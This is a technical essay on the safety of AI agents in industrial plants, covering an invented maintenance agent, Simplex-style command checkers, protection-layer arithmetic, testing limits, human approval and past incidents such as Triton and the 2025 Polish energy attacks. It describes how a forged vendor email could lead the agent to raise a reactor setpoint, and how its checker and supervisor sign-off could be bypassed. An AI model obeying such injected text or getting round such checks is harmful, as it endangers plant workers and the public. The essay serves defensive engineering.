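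The maintenance agent is in the same position as the compiler. The company gives it a standing account for changing setpoints, and anyone whose email it reads can influence how it uses that account. With capabilities, the agent would have no standing account. An engineer starting a repair would give it permission to lower one setpoint for four hours, and a vendor's email would give it no permission. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents for this reason.

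However, capabilities protect an agent less well than a compiler. A compiler has separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right capability to each. A model receives the engineer's task and the vendor's text in the same input, and might use the engineer's capability to follow instructions in the vendor's text. The capability still limits the damage. If it only allows the agent to lower the setpoint, a forged notice cannot make the agent raise it.

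### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a design for using a complex component that nobody can verify. Engineers verify a simple controller and a switching rule and let the complex component act only while the simple controller could still take over safely.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They restrict the fast program to reordering the items, so it cannot add, delete or alter any. The system then checks that the list is in order, and uses the slow program if the result is wrong or late. It always sorts correctly, even if someone replaces the fast program.

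A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller can recover from the state the command leads to. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

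The original report on industrial control, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), describes a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members put bugs of their choice into the control software, and the bugs could not degrade the control.

For the reactor, the simple controller could be a fixed loop that returns the temperature to 80 °C with full cooling. Before accepting a setpoint from the agent, the command checker would calculate whether that loop could still return the reactor to 80 °C. During a bypass, the checker should require a larger margin. The calculation needs a good model of the reactor, because in many reactors the reaction produces more heat as the temperature rises, and beyond some temperature full cooling is no longer enough.

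Sha and colleagues also require the safety unit to handle all communication between the untrusted software and everything outside its own module. The maintenance agent does not meet this condition, because its setpoint changes go through the checker but its bypass requests go to a supervisor. To meet it, the company would have to route both through the checker, which could then refuse the dangerous combination.

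### When protection layers share an agent

*Layer of protection analysis* is a common way to estimate how often a hazard gets past all of a plant's defences. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes the version that the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) prefers. The analyst lists every event that could start the accident, multiplies each event's frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails, and adds the results.

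Suppose the reactor's cooling pump fails 0.1 times a year. The process control system should start a standby pump, but fails to do so with probability 0.1. The SIS fails to shut off the feed with probability 0.005. The hazard rate is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 per year, or one runaway reaction in 20,000 years

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Now suppose that a shared agent leaves both layers disabled with probability 0.001 per demand, perhaps by switching off the standby pump for maintenance after someone has signed its bypass request. The rate becomes:

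0.1 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.005) ≈ 0.00015 per year

Independent failures disable both layers once in 2,000 demands. The agent disables both in a further one in 1,000, so the hazard is three times as frequent as it would be without the agent. If pump failures occur at random times, a probability of 0.001 corresponds to about nine hours a year with both layers disabled, which few owners would notice in their records.

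The shared agent makes improving the SIS much less effective. A tenfold improvement, to 0.0005, would have cut the original hazard rate by 90%. With the shared agent, it cuts the rate only from 0.00015 to about 0.000105, or 30%.

An owner who cannot estimate the agent's effect can still calculate an upper limit on the hazard rate. The two layers cannot fail together more often than the SIS fails, so the rate cannot exceed 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year. But this limit is ten times the original figure, and it holds only if the 0.005 already includes any effect of the agent on the SIS.

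The agent can also start the accident. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives guidance on this kind of analysis. The Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of UK regulators and companies, wrote it after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. If a process control failure starts the event, the guidance's conservative approach gives no credit for protection by the same control system unless the functions are completely independent. A wrong setpoint from the agent is a clear case, since the control loop will carry it out, leaving only the SIS to prevent the accident. To add no more than 0.00005 accidents per year, the agent could send a dangerous setpoint at most once in a hundred years.

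Under IEC 61511, the process control system and the SIS must not share a device whose failure could both create a demand on the SIS and stop it from responding, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes this rule from the British edition of the standard. The same analysis would be sensible for an agent that can change setpoints and influence bypasses, although an agent is not literally such a device.

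### More demands on the SIS

Chambers estimates how often people cause demands by multiplying the probability of an error by the number of opportunities. If operators select the wrong fuel tank once in 200 attempts and fill a tank 50 times a year, the expected rate is 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 errors a year. An agent with the same error rate could cause far more demands because it can act more often. If it changed setpoints 2,000 times a year, the expected rate would be 10 dangerous errors a year.

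The effect of ten demands a year depends on how the SIS fails. Suppose its shut-off function develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate of 0.01 a year, and technicians test it once a year. A failure goes undetected for half a year on average, so the average probability that the function is not working is 0.01 × ½ = 0.005.

Multiplying ten demands by 0.005 gives 0.05 accidents a year, which cannot be right. The function fails only 0.01 times a year, and each failure can lead to at most one accident before someone discovers it. If demands arrive at random with frequency D, the test interval is T and the failure rate is λ, a better approximation is:

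hazard rate = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / DT]

| Demands per year | Demands × 0.005 | Better approximation of hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

As demands become more frequent, the hazard rate approaches the failure rate of 0.01 a year, because a demand almost always arrives before the next test. At ten demands a year, the average wait for a demand is about five weeks. Monthly testing would reduce the hazard rate to about 0.003 a year.

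At ten demands a year, the function operates in high-demand mode under IEC 61508. In that mode, a rate of 0.01 dangerous failures a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, corresponds to SIL 1. The same equipment qualified for SIL 2 at a low demand rate.

The figures assume that every demand would lead to an accident if the SIS did nothing. Operators may correct many wrong setpoints before the reactor overheats. If they catch nine in ten, only one such demand a year remains. Even then, the hazard rate would be 0.0037 a year, far above the 0.0002 a year (one accident in 5,000 years) that the company was willing to tolerate.

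### How much testing can prove

These calculations need a failure probability for the agent, and the obvious way to get one is by testing. If the agent fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the agent must pass roughly three divided by the limit tests without a failure, because an agent whose p equals the limit would have only about a 5% chance of doing so.

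| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.001 or more | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.0001 or more | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

In the pump example, the agent would add less than a tenth of the original hazard rate only if it disabled both layers less than once in 20,000 demands. Showing this would take about 60,000 failure-free tests. A company could run that many in simulation, using many copies of the agent at once. Making the tests count as evidence about the plant is harder, because the calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the agent stays the same.

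Replacing the model violates the last assumption. If an agent passed 3,000 tests with its old model and 300 with the new one, only the 300 count for the new version, and they support a limit no lower than 0.01. The new version may make fewer mistakes overall and still fail on a case that the old one handled. Rewriting the prompt creates the same problem, since it can change the agent's behaviour in any situation. Engineers can sometimes argue that a change to ordinary code affects only one function, but they have no comparable argument for a change to a model.

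Independence is also doubtful for an agent that keeps notes, because one mistake can influence many later actions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimation from such dependent records as an open problem, along with changes in conditions after deployment. The paper proposes dividing an agent's safety guarantee among three separately certified layers. One checks the plan against instructions and rules, another checks the state of the surroundings, and the third checks the physical execution.

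If each of the three guarantees holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97, even if their failures are related. This bound is useful, but testing is still needed. An overall failure probability below 0.0001 would require each layer to stay below about 0.00003, and showing that by testing alone would take some 90,000 failure-free runs per layer.

Attackers break the assumption that tests resemble real use. Suppose one email in a million would make the agent raise the setpoint. Running 30,000 tests with randomly chosen emails would have only a 3% chance of revealing the problem. But an attacker who finds such an email can send it, and the agent will then fail almost every time. The attacker can also wait for a bypass, so the shared failure probability of 0.001 would no longer apply. Testers who imitate attackers can find such emails, but if they find none, they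 learn little about what a more skilled attacker could do.

A proof that every setpoint goes through a verified checker holds regardless of how often each input occurs. Testing is still useful for estimating how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, and therefore how many demands it will place on the checker and the SIS.

### Credit for human approval

In the invented plant, a supervisor approves each bypass request. The supervisor works under Biba's ring policy, reading untrusted requests and checking them before acting. How much protection this adds depends on what information the supervisor can see that the agent could not.

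The Process Safety Leadership Group gives credit for one person checking another only if the check is independent, effective, a formal part of the procedure and recorded. It warns that checking often reduces risk less than people expect. Colleagues may be reluctant to challenge someone experienced, and people may take less care when they know someone will check their work. The guidance is about people checking people, but its four levels of dependency fit an agent well. The examples here are inferred for the invented plant.

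| Dependency | How the supervisor might check a bypass request |
|---|---|
| Complete | Reads the agent's summary and signs |
| High | Reads the vendor notice that the agent attached |
| Moderate | Also looks up the sensor's history in the historian |
| Low | Phones the vendor on a known number, and checks the bypass and setpoint on the control system's own screen |

At complete dependency, there is no good reason to expect the supervisor to find a mistake that the agent missed. A supervisor who read the attached notice would catch a misquoted figure, but not a forged notice. Under the guidance, a check has no benefit if the error is in an information source that both parties use.

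In the pump example, suppose the probability that the agent disables both layers is 0.001 without a human check. If a supervisor stops nine in ten of these cases, the probability falls to 0.0001 and the hazard rate falls from 0.00015 to 0.00006 a year, close to the original figure. If the supervisor relies on the agent's summary, the hazard rate stays at 0.00015 a year.

An owner should probably claim no more than a tenfold risk reduction for human approval of an agent's actions. The Process Safety Leadership Group sets that limit for instrumented protection that does not comply with IEC 61511, and Chambers applies it to an alarm that needs an operator's response. Neither limit was written for approval of an agent's actions, but it would be odd to trust that approval more than an operator's response to an alarm. In a presentation on human factors, Chambers (2016) calls it "problematic" to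 demonstrate that operators and their tasks are independent. The Leadership Group advises companies that cannot justify a figure to claim no risk reduction.

The technician who applies the bypass adds little further credit, because someone who checks that the form is signed and names the right sensor will catch a mistyped label but has no reason to question the repair.

Approval also misses omissions, because a check usually starts with an action. If the agent never drafts the request to end a bypass, nobody has a request to review. A timer that raises an alarm when the repair should be finished would catch this better than another approval step.

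Human approval is poorly suited to setpoint changes because there are so many of them. At 2,000 a year, a supervisor would have to examine about eight every working day, nearly all of them correct. The company could let the command checker handle routine changes and send the supervisor only those that raise the temperature or occur during a bypass, which would leave the supervisor time to phone the vendor.

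## Incidents that crossed between connected systems

The calculations for the invented plant assume a failure rate for the shared agent. Incident reports cannot supply a better figure, but they show how faults and intruders have moved from weakly protected systems into better protected ones. None of the best-known cases involved an AI agent at the affected plant, although AI played a part in others, such as an intrusion at a Mexican water utility. The older cases are still useful because most of them depended on a link between systems that someone had set up for ordinary work, and a bridging agent is also a link between systems.

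### Three nuclear plants

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer reached the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A worm is a program that copies itself between machines without anyone directing it. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear, had linked the plant network to its corporate network, whose firewall blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. However, a consultant who supplied software to the company had a private line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's server and came in through that line, according to an information notice from the NRC (2003).

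The worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate. Operators lost the safety parameter display, which combines key safety measurements on one screen, for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The control and protection functions kept working, so the NRC did not count the event as significant. HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003) reports that the display had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect, and that the plant had been offline since February 2002 because of a hole in the reactor head. OODA Loop (2003) reported that NRC regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or to send data only outwards. This probably explains why the worm spread no further.

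In February 2002, the NRC issued an order warning operators about outside connections of this type, which bypass network protection. The company's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers also did not know that Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness six months before the worm arrived. Afterwards, the company installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks and required staff to document every outside connection. A company that adds a hosted agent creates a similar connection to the model's supplier, and could easily make the same mistake if only its IT department knows about the connection.

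The incident at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, took place entirely within the plant's own control network. On 19 August 2006, both of Unit 3's recirculation pumps, which drive water through the reactor core, stopped. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, as their procedures required. An information notice from the NRC (2007) attributes the failure to excessive network traffic, which had made the pumps' controllers stop responding. On a basic network, some messages go to every device, and each device spends time reading them even if they are meant for another. Tests at the plant confirmed that enough traffic could freeze the pump controllers and that the existing network could carry that much.

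Nobody established where the traffic came from. A controller in the water-treatment system failed at the same moment, and The Register (2007) reported that it appeared to have flooded the network. The controller's manufacturer gave the operator information suggesting that the flood had caused the failure, though the manufacturer had an obvious interest in that explanation. In a letter to two members of Congress, the NRC (2007) ruled out an outside source, because the control network had no connection beyond the plant and nobody could reach the controllers remotely.

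The NRC requires safety systems to keep working when other systems fail, and at Browns Ferry they did, but the rule does not limit how often the other systems may fail. According to the NRC's notice, the event "unnecessarily challenged" the safety systems and put the reactor in a potentially unstable condition, with high power and low water flow. The pump controllers were not safety equipment, and the plant's staff learned how much network traffic the controllers could tolerate only after they had failed. An agent stuck in a loop could also send enough traffic to make such controllers fail, so even a read-only agent needs a rate limit. Browns Ferry's operator disconnected the controllers from the network before restarting the reactor and later installed firewalls to protect them.

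The incident most like one that a bridging agent might cause happened at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. On 7 March 2008, an engineer updated the software on a business-network computer that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was meant to keep the data on both systems the same, Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post*. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems responded to the missing data as if the cooling water had dropped, and they shut the reactor down for 48 hours.

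According to Ibanez's *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2008), which quotes the same newspaper story, the company's technicians knew that some business and control computers could exchange data in both directions, but the engineer who installed the update did not. It is unclear whether anyone had assessed the link. The company then physically removed the connections between its business and control systems, according to a magazine summary in Media Monarchy's *software update brings down nuclear power plant* (2008).

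The computer at Hatch was used for monitoring, so an owner who looked only at its purpose would have called its connection read-only, but the connection could also write. The shutdown was a safe response to missing data, and the plant's operator said the plant was never in danger. A link like this could do more harm if it overwrote a falling value with an old, normal one and the safety system had no other source for the measurement. An agent that fills gaps in plant data with plausible estimates might hide a falling value in the same way.

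### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies by opening circuit breakers remotely. The US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, relies on interviews at six organisations because the investigators could not review the technical evidence themselves. The companies believed the attackers had obtained legitimate usernames and passwords beforehand.

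*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes the attackers' path in more detail. The attack began when office staff opened malicious email attachments. The attackers then stole credentials on the office networks and used the companies' own remote-access connections to reach the control networks. Those connections apparently needed only a password, and nobody seems to have monitored the control networks for unusual activity. The attackers may have spent six months or more preparing.

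The two accounts disagree about the role of malware that investigators found at all three companies. CISA said its role remained unknown. SANS and E-ISAC concluded that the malware helped the attackers get in and slowed the recovery, but could not have caused the outage. In their account, the attackers caused it directly, using the control software that the companies already used. If this is right, each command appeared legitimate when it reached the equipment, like the setpoint that a forged vendor notice prompts in the invented plant.

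Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but the companies were still working under restrictions two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of consumers.

After the attack, CISA advised owners to enforce monitoring-only access with a data diode rather than rely on software configuration or permissions. By that standard, removing write permission from an agent's historian account is not enough to make the agent read-only. CISA also advised that operators control remote access and limit its duration, much like the four-hour permission that an engineer could give the maintenance agent under Hardy's scheme.

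### An intruder in a safety system

The 2017 attack known as Triton is the clearest case of an intruder reaching an SIS. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others broke into a refinery's systems between May and September 2017 and installed malware on its safety system. According to the indictment, the malware would have let the system operate unsafely while it appeared to work normally. No court had tested these allegations when the department published its summary.

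The link was an engineering workstation, the computer from which engineers load programs into the safety controllers. FireEye, the security company that investigated, found that the attacker had remotely accessed this workstation and used it to try to reprogram the controllers (CircleID, 2017). According to the security company Tripwire, the attacker already had access to the process control system and could have shut the plant down from there. FireEye thought the attacker went on to the SIS to cause as much damage as possible.

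The same intruder had access to both the control system and the SIS, so the two were no longer independent layers of protection. Certifying the logic solver alone would have made no difference, because a logic solver is supposed to accept programs from its engineering workstation.

A fault in the malware exposed the attack by sending the safety controllers into their safe state, which automatically shut down the refinery. The indictment alleges that this happened twice. The fail-safe design protected the plant, but only because the attacker had made a mistake. Without the fault, the malware might have stayed in the controllers until a dangerous condition required them to act.

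The indictment does not name the refinery. The British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, and earlier accounts identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex, according to Hart Energy. Urgent Communications' *Indictment of Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* says the charges also show how intruders can use access to an office network to reach control equipment. Tripwire reported that FireEye later disclosed a second site, where the intruder spent nearly a year in the corporate networks before reaching the SIS engineering workstation. An agent that read office email and had access to such a workstation would give an intruder a much shorter route to it.

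### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries fuel from the US Gulf coast to the north-east. On 7 May 2021, the company discovered that its office network was infected with ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a US Senate committee a month later that the attackers had probably entered through an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using and that required only a password.

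The company stopped the whole pipeline that morning and began restarting it five days later. Blount said the company wanted to keep the ransomware from spreading to the control computers, and investigators found no sign that it had. Some news reports said the reason was that the company could not bill its customers without the office systems. Under either explanation, the pipeline's operation depended on the office systems. Blount's explanation implies that the company could not be sure quickly enough that the control computers were separate from those systems. If billing was the reason, the pipeline could still physically run but the company could not do business, and a network diagram would not have shown that dependence.

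A plant with a bridging agent could face the same choice. If the staff suspected that someone had been feeding the agent false documents, they would need to know which setpoints and bypass requests those documents had influenced. Without a record of this, the cautious decision would be to stop production.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes the attacks as purely destructive. In August 2026, the team disclosed another victim, a smaller heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents.

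At the wind and solar farms, the attackers entered through remote-access equipment that was reachable from the internet and required only a password. They damaged the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator. The operator lost contact with the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heat plant, the attackers gained privileged accounts on the office network and tried to erase the computers. Security software stopped the erasure on more than 100 machines where it had already begun.

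CERT Polska notes that companies in this industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may give access to many sites. According to its report, the attackers took over operators' computers at some of the farms through an administrator account with a default password, then destroyed the computers' data. Where a computer had a different password, the attackers tried and failed to break it, and the computer's data survived. This comparison covers few sites and was not a designed experiment, but the attackers, the date and the type of equipment were the same.

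The smaller heat plant is the more instructive case for a bridging agent, because the attackers reached it from a wind farm with which it had no direct relationship. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the route:

1. The attackers took over a wind farm's remote-access equipment.
2. From there they reached a mobile router through which the farm exchanged data with the grid operator.
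3. The router gave them access to the grid operator's private mobile network, where any device could contact any other.
4. One of those devices was a controller at the heat plant. It still had its default password, and it was connected to the plant's control systems.

The attackers explored the plant's network for eleven days and then stopped a steam turbine and the water-treatment system. The plant's main firewall had blocked their attempts to log in, but they had entered by a route that bypassed it, as the worm had at Davis-Besse. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat.

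The grid operator required each farm to exchange data with it over a simple serial connection, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to attack the operator's own systems. The wind farm complied, but no requirement covered the router's administration interface, through which the attackers got onto the private network. An assessor who checked the farm against the operator's rules would therefore have found nothing wrong.

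A company could leave the same gap around an agent. It might send every setpoint through a certified command checker but leave the administrator page for editing the checker's limits open to the office network. Someone on that network could then loosen the limits, and the checker would let unsafe setpoints through.

CERT Polska advises plants to trust a private network no more than the internet if they cannot verify its configuration. The heat plant had no control over the grid operator's network, and a plant owner likewise has no control over the network of a company that hosts an agent's model.

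Sources disagree about who carried out the Polish attacks and how dangerous they were. CERT Polska linked the attacks in the January report to a group that The Hacker News (2026) connects with Russia's Federal Security Service, whereas the security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different group with moderate confidence. A formal attribution to the Federal Security Service followed in July 2026, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, but CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant. A senior minister said that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, but CERT Polska wrote that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid. Both may be right if the minister was thinking of the large heat plant.

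### The cases compared

| Case | Starting point | Link | What it reached | What limited the harm | Had anyone assessed the link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | A consultant's infected server | Private line behind the firewall, then the corporate network | Safety display and process computer | Separate protection functions and an analogue backup | Partly. IT staff had handled an order on such links but had not told plant engineers |
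| Browns Ferry, 2006 | Unknown source on the control network | Shared control network | Pump controllers | Manual shutdown, with safety systems intact | Partly. Rules protected the safety systems, but the plant tested the pump controllers only afterwards |
| Hatch, 2008 | Update on a business computer | Two-way data synchronisation | Data used by safety systems | Safety systems treated missing data as dangerous | Unclear. Technicians knew of the link |
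| Ukraine, 2015 | Office email | Remote access with stolen credentials | Circuit breakers | Manual operation | Unknown |
| Triton, 2017 | Office network, according to the indictment | SIS engineering workstation | Safety controllers | A fault in the malware triggered a safe shutdown | Unknown |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Old remote-access account | None that attackers are known to have used | Office systems only | The company stopped the pipeline itself | Probably not. Nobody was supposed to be using the account |
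| Polish heat plant, 2025 | A wind farm's remote-access equipment | Grid operator's private mobile network | Turbine and water-treatment controllers | Operators reloaded backups | Partly. Rules covered the data connection but not the router's administration |

Most of the links were legitimate. A consultant needed to deliver software, engineers wanted matching data, and grid companies had to operate distant equipment. A search for unauthorised cables would have missed nearly all of these links. It would have been more useful to ask what else each one could carry. Some employees at Davis-Besse and Hatch knew this, but the information had not reached the people who needed it.

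Shared or stolen credentials were important to the attacks in Ukraine and Poland, and a forgotten account let attackers into Colonial Pipeline. In each case the equipment accepted the intruder as a legitimate user. Giving an agent a permanent account on the control system adds another credential to protect.

Triton, the gravest of these seven cases, is the only one in which an engineering workstation mattered and the only one in which somebody tampered with a safety instrumented system (SIS). The evidence that an intruder can cross from an ordinary network into a safety system therefore consists mainly of that attack, which failed, and a second site where the intruder got as far as the workstation. This is enough to establish that such a crossing is possible, but it would be wrong to cite all seven cases as examples.

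Hidden dependence on data or network capacity caused the incidents at Hatch and Browns Ferry. Neither involved an intruder or a stolen password, so security measures aimed at attackers would have done little at either plant. Stronger authentication might have prevented the outages in Ukraine but would have allowed the Hatch update, since the computer was authorised to synchronise data. A traffic limit would have protected the pumps at Browns Ferry but been useless in Ukraine, where a few commands opened the breakers. An agent can cause trouble in all of these ways, so protecting it against only one type of incident is not enough.

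The cases are more alike in what limited the harm. Except at the large Polish heat plant, where software blocked the erasure, it was usually something that did not depend on the link: an analogue display, manual operation, a stored backup, or a controller's own response to a fault. Operators of a plant with an agent would lose this kind of protection if they could read the reactor temperature only through the agent's summaries, or if they kept their backups where the agent could overwrite them.

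### What incident reports cannot show

All seven cases involve connected systems because an incident cannot cross between systems that are not connected. To measure how dangerous links are, one would need to know how many plants have them and how many of those have had no incidents. If 9,000 of 10,000 plants connected their office and control networks, and the connection made no difference to their risk, about nine in ten incidents would still occur at connected plants. No public register lists such connections, so nobody can calculate the incident rate needed for comparison.

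Attacks that are stopped by separation between systems are rarely reported. One possible example appears in a summary by the US Department of Justice, which alleges that a Russian group sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and other organisations between 2014 and 2017. Some of the emails worked, and the group got into the business network of a company that operates a nuclear plant, on computers with no direct connection to control equipment. The summary mentions no physical damage there. Separation may have protected the plant, or the group may have chosen to stop, since prosecutors say it wanted access that Russia could use later. In Ukraine, intruders also got into the networks of three more organisations without affecting their operations, and CISA does not explain why.

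Companies also have some choice about what they disclose. The NRC published its notice on Davis-Besse seven months after the worm struck. According to CBS News, the agency blamed the delay on the plant's operator, which had only recently acknowledged the effects. Three of the seven cases come from American nuclear plants, whose operators must report events to a regulator that publishes many of its findings. Chemical plants may have had more such incidents but published fewer of them.

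Some incidents go unrecognised. When a turbine stopped at the smaller Polish heat plant during maintenance, staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made an error and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. It now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record contrasts this with the narrower reporting duty under the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity law.

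Under-reporting makes a lack of reported crossings weaker evidence that crossings are rare. If 3,000 plant-years had passed without a crossing, an analyst could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000 plant-years. But if plants recognise and report only one crossing in five, 3,000 plant-years without a report provide only as much evidence as 600 plant-years without a crossing, and the 95% limit rises to one in 200.

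Evidence can disappear even when a plant reports an incident. In Poland, the attackers destroyed the controller they had entered through, and the operators erased the logs on other controllers by resetting them to restore production. Investigators could reconstruct the attackers' route partly because a router with old software had kept its records through a reset. At Browns Ferry, the source of the traffic is still unknown, and much of what the US government knows about what happened in Ukraine comes from interviews.

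Learning from famous cases can also lead people to miss other risks. In *OT cyber policy*, Messieh (2024) criticises policy for focusing on specific events with "tunnel vision" instead of the whole system. A company that studied only Triton might lock down its engineering workstations but overlook a mobile router, or a supervisor who signs whatever the agent drafts.

An incident with a bridging agent could be even harder to recognise than the one in Poland. The setpoint would come from the usual account during a real repair, so it would look like a mistake by the agent or an engineer. To tell an attack from an error, investigators would need to see which documents the model had read before it sent the command. The company would have to store that record where neither the agent nor a routine reset could erase it.

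## AI agents in industrial use

Many industrial companies use AI in their plants, but published figures rarely separate agents from older kinds of AI, such as cameras that check products for defects. This makes it hard to tell how many plants have an agent that can change a setpoint. Intruders have used AI to look for industrial equipment, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no well-documented public case of an agent causing harm in the plant that deployed it.

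### What the surveys count

Cisco and the research firm Sapio surveyed more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries. RCR Wireless (2026) reported in April that 61% of their organisations were running AI in live operations. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) divides these into 20% with mature deployments at scale and 41% with broad deployments across several sites. Another 25% had early deployments in some areas, which would raise the total to 86% if counted, and the remaining 14% were exploring AI or running pilots.

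The report covers agents and many other technologies, including machine vision, self-driving vehicles that move materials, and AI for OT security. A company that inspects labels with cameras at several sites would count towards the 61% even if it used no agents.

Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* (2026), an October press release, reports another Sapio survey, of 2,000 managers and executives in more than 40 countries. In it, 70% said their organisations used AI in operational environments. Again, this figure covers AI of any kind. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a July survey by Takepoint Research on AI for OT security. In that survey, 87.7% of respondents were using such AI or at least evaluating, piloting or planning it, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions.

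All these companies have a commercial interest in their findings, though this does not make their figures false. Cisco makes network equipment, and 97% of the leaders in its survey expected AI to increase their connectivity needs significantly. Claroty and Nozomi Networks sell OT security, so they benefit if customers believe that AI is spreading quickly and needs protection.

Surveys on the same subject can also differ widely. Claroty found that 58% of operators had suffered a cyberattack affecting their operational environments in the past year. In a survey by the SANS training institute, only 34% had experienced any OT cyber incident (Zorz, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, 2026). The SANS figure should be higher, because it also covers incidents that are not attacks or do not affect operations. Differences in respondents and question wording probably explain much of the gap.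 Sponsorship alone does not explain it, because Claroty also sponsored the SANS survey (Claroty, *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, 2026). Given a gap this large, the difference between Cisco's 61% and Claroty's 70% means little.

The evidence on agents in particular comes mostly from statements by people in the industry. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that AI is moving from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some companies are exploring agents in mining and at battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security, and does not say how many companies are doing this. Lee's description of companies as "exploring" agents is consistent with the earlier account by Krans and Idzikowski, who put most industrial agents at the monitoring stage.

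### AI that comes with the equipment

A plant can acquire AI through the equipment it buys, without a separate project to install it. CISA reports that some OT vendors build models into their devices to help operators, for example by predicting changes in a power grid's frequency. It also expects more "intelligent devices" with AI for engineering and for modifying control. Some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work, so replacing an old device with one of these could open a path from the control network to a vendor's servers.

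CISA advises owners to use the contract to require the vendor to describe the AI features, list the software components and disclose where the models run. The owner should be able to turn AI features off, and should ask whether the product works without constant internet access. The vendor should also tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such warnings would help a certifier, because a fault that one customer discovers in a hosted model probably affects every plant that uses the same version.

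An AI agent with a hosted model would add another third-party connection, which owners may not be ready to supervise. In Claroty's survey, 75% of respondents reported at least one incident that involved third-party access and affected operations, and 49% monitored third-party connections only partially or not at all. Claroty sells tools for securing this access, so the figures call for some caution.

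### The December 2025 guidance for OT

The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 is the most specific official advice on AI in industrial plants. Its examples mention language models and agents by name only at the business levels, but the agencies do not forbid their use at lower levels.

The table paraphrases the main advice and compares it with the maintenance agent in the invented plant.

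| Advice | The maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Prefer designs that push data out of OT, or pass it through a broker, without lasting inward access | Does not comply, because it has standing accounts on the historian and the control system |
| Limit AI's active control of OT without a person in the loop | Complies for bypass requests but not for setpoints, which nobody approves |
| Keep a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control | Could comply, because the control loop works without the agent |
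| Log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines | Depends on its account, which at SL 2 it could share with another program |
| Test on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic non-production systems | Could comply with a simulated reactor |

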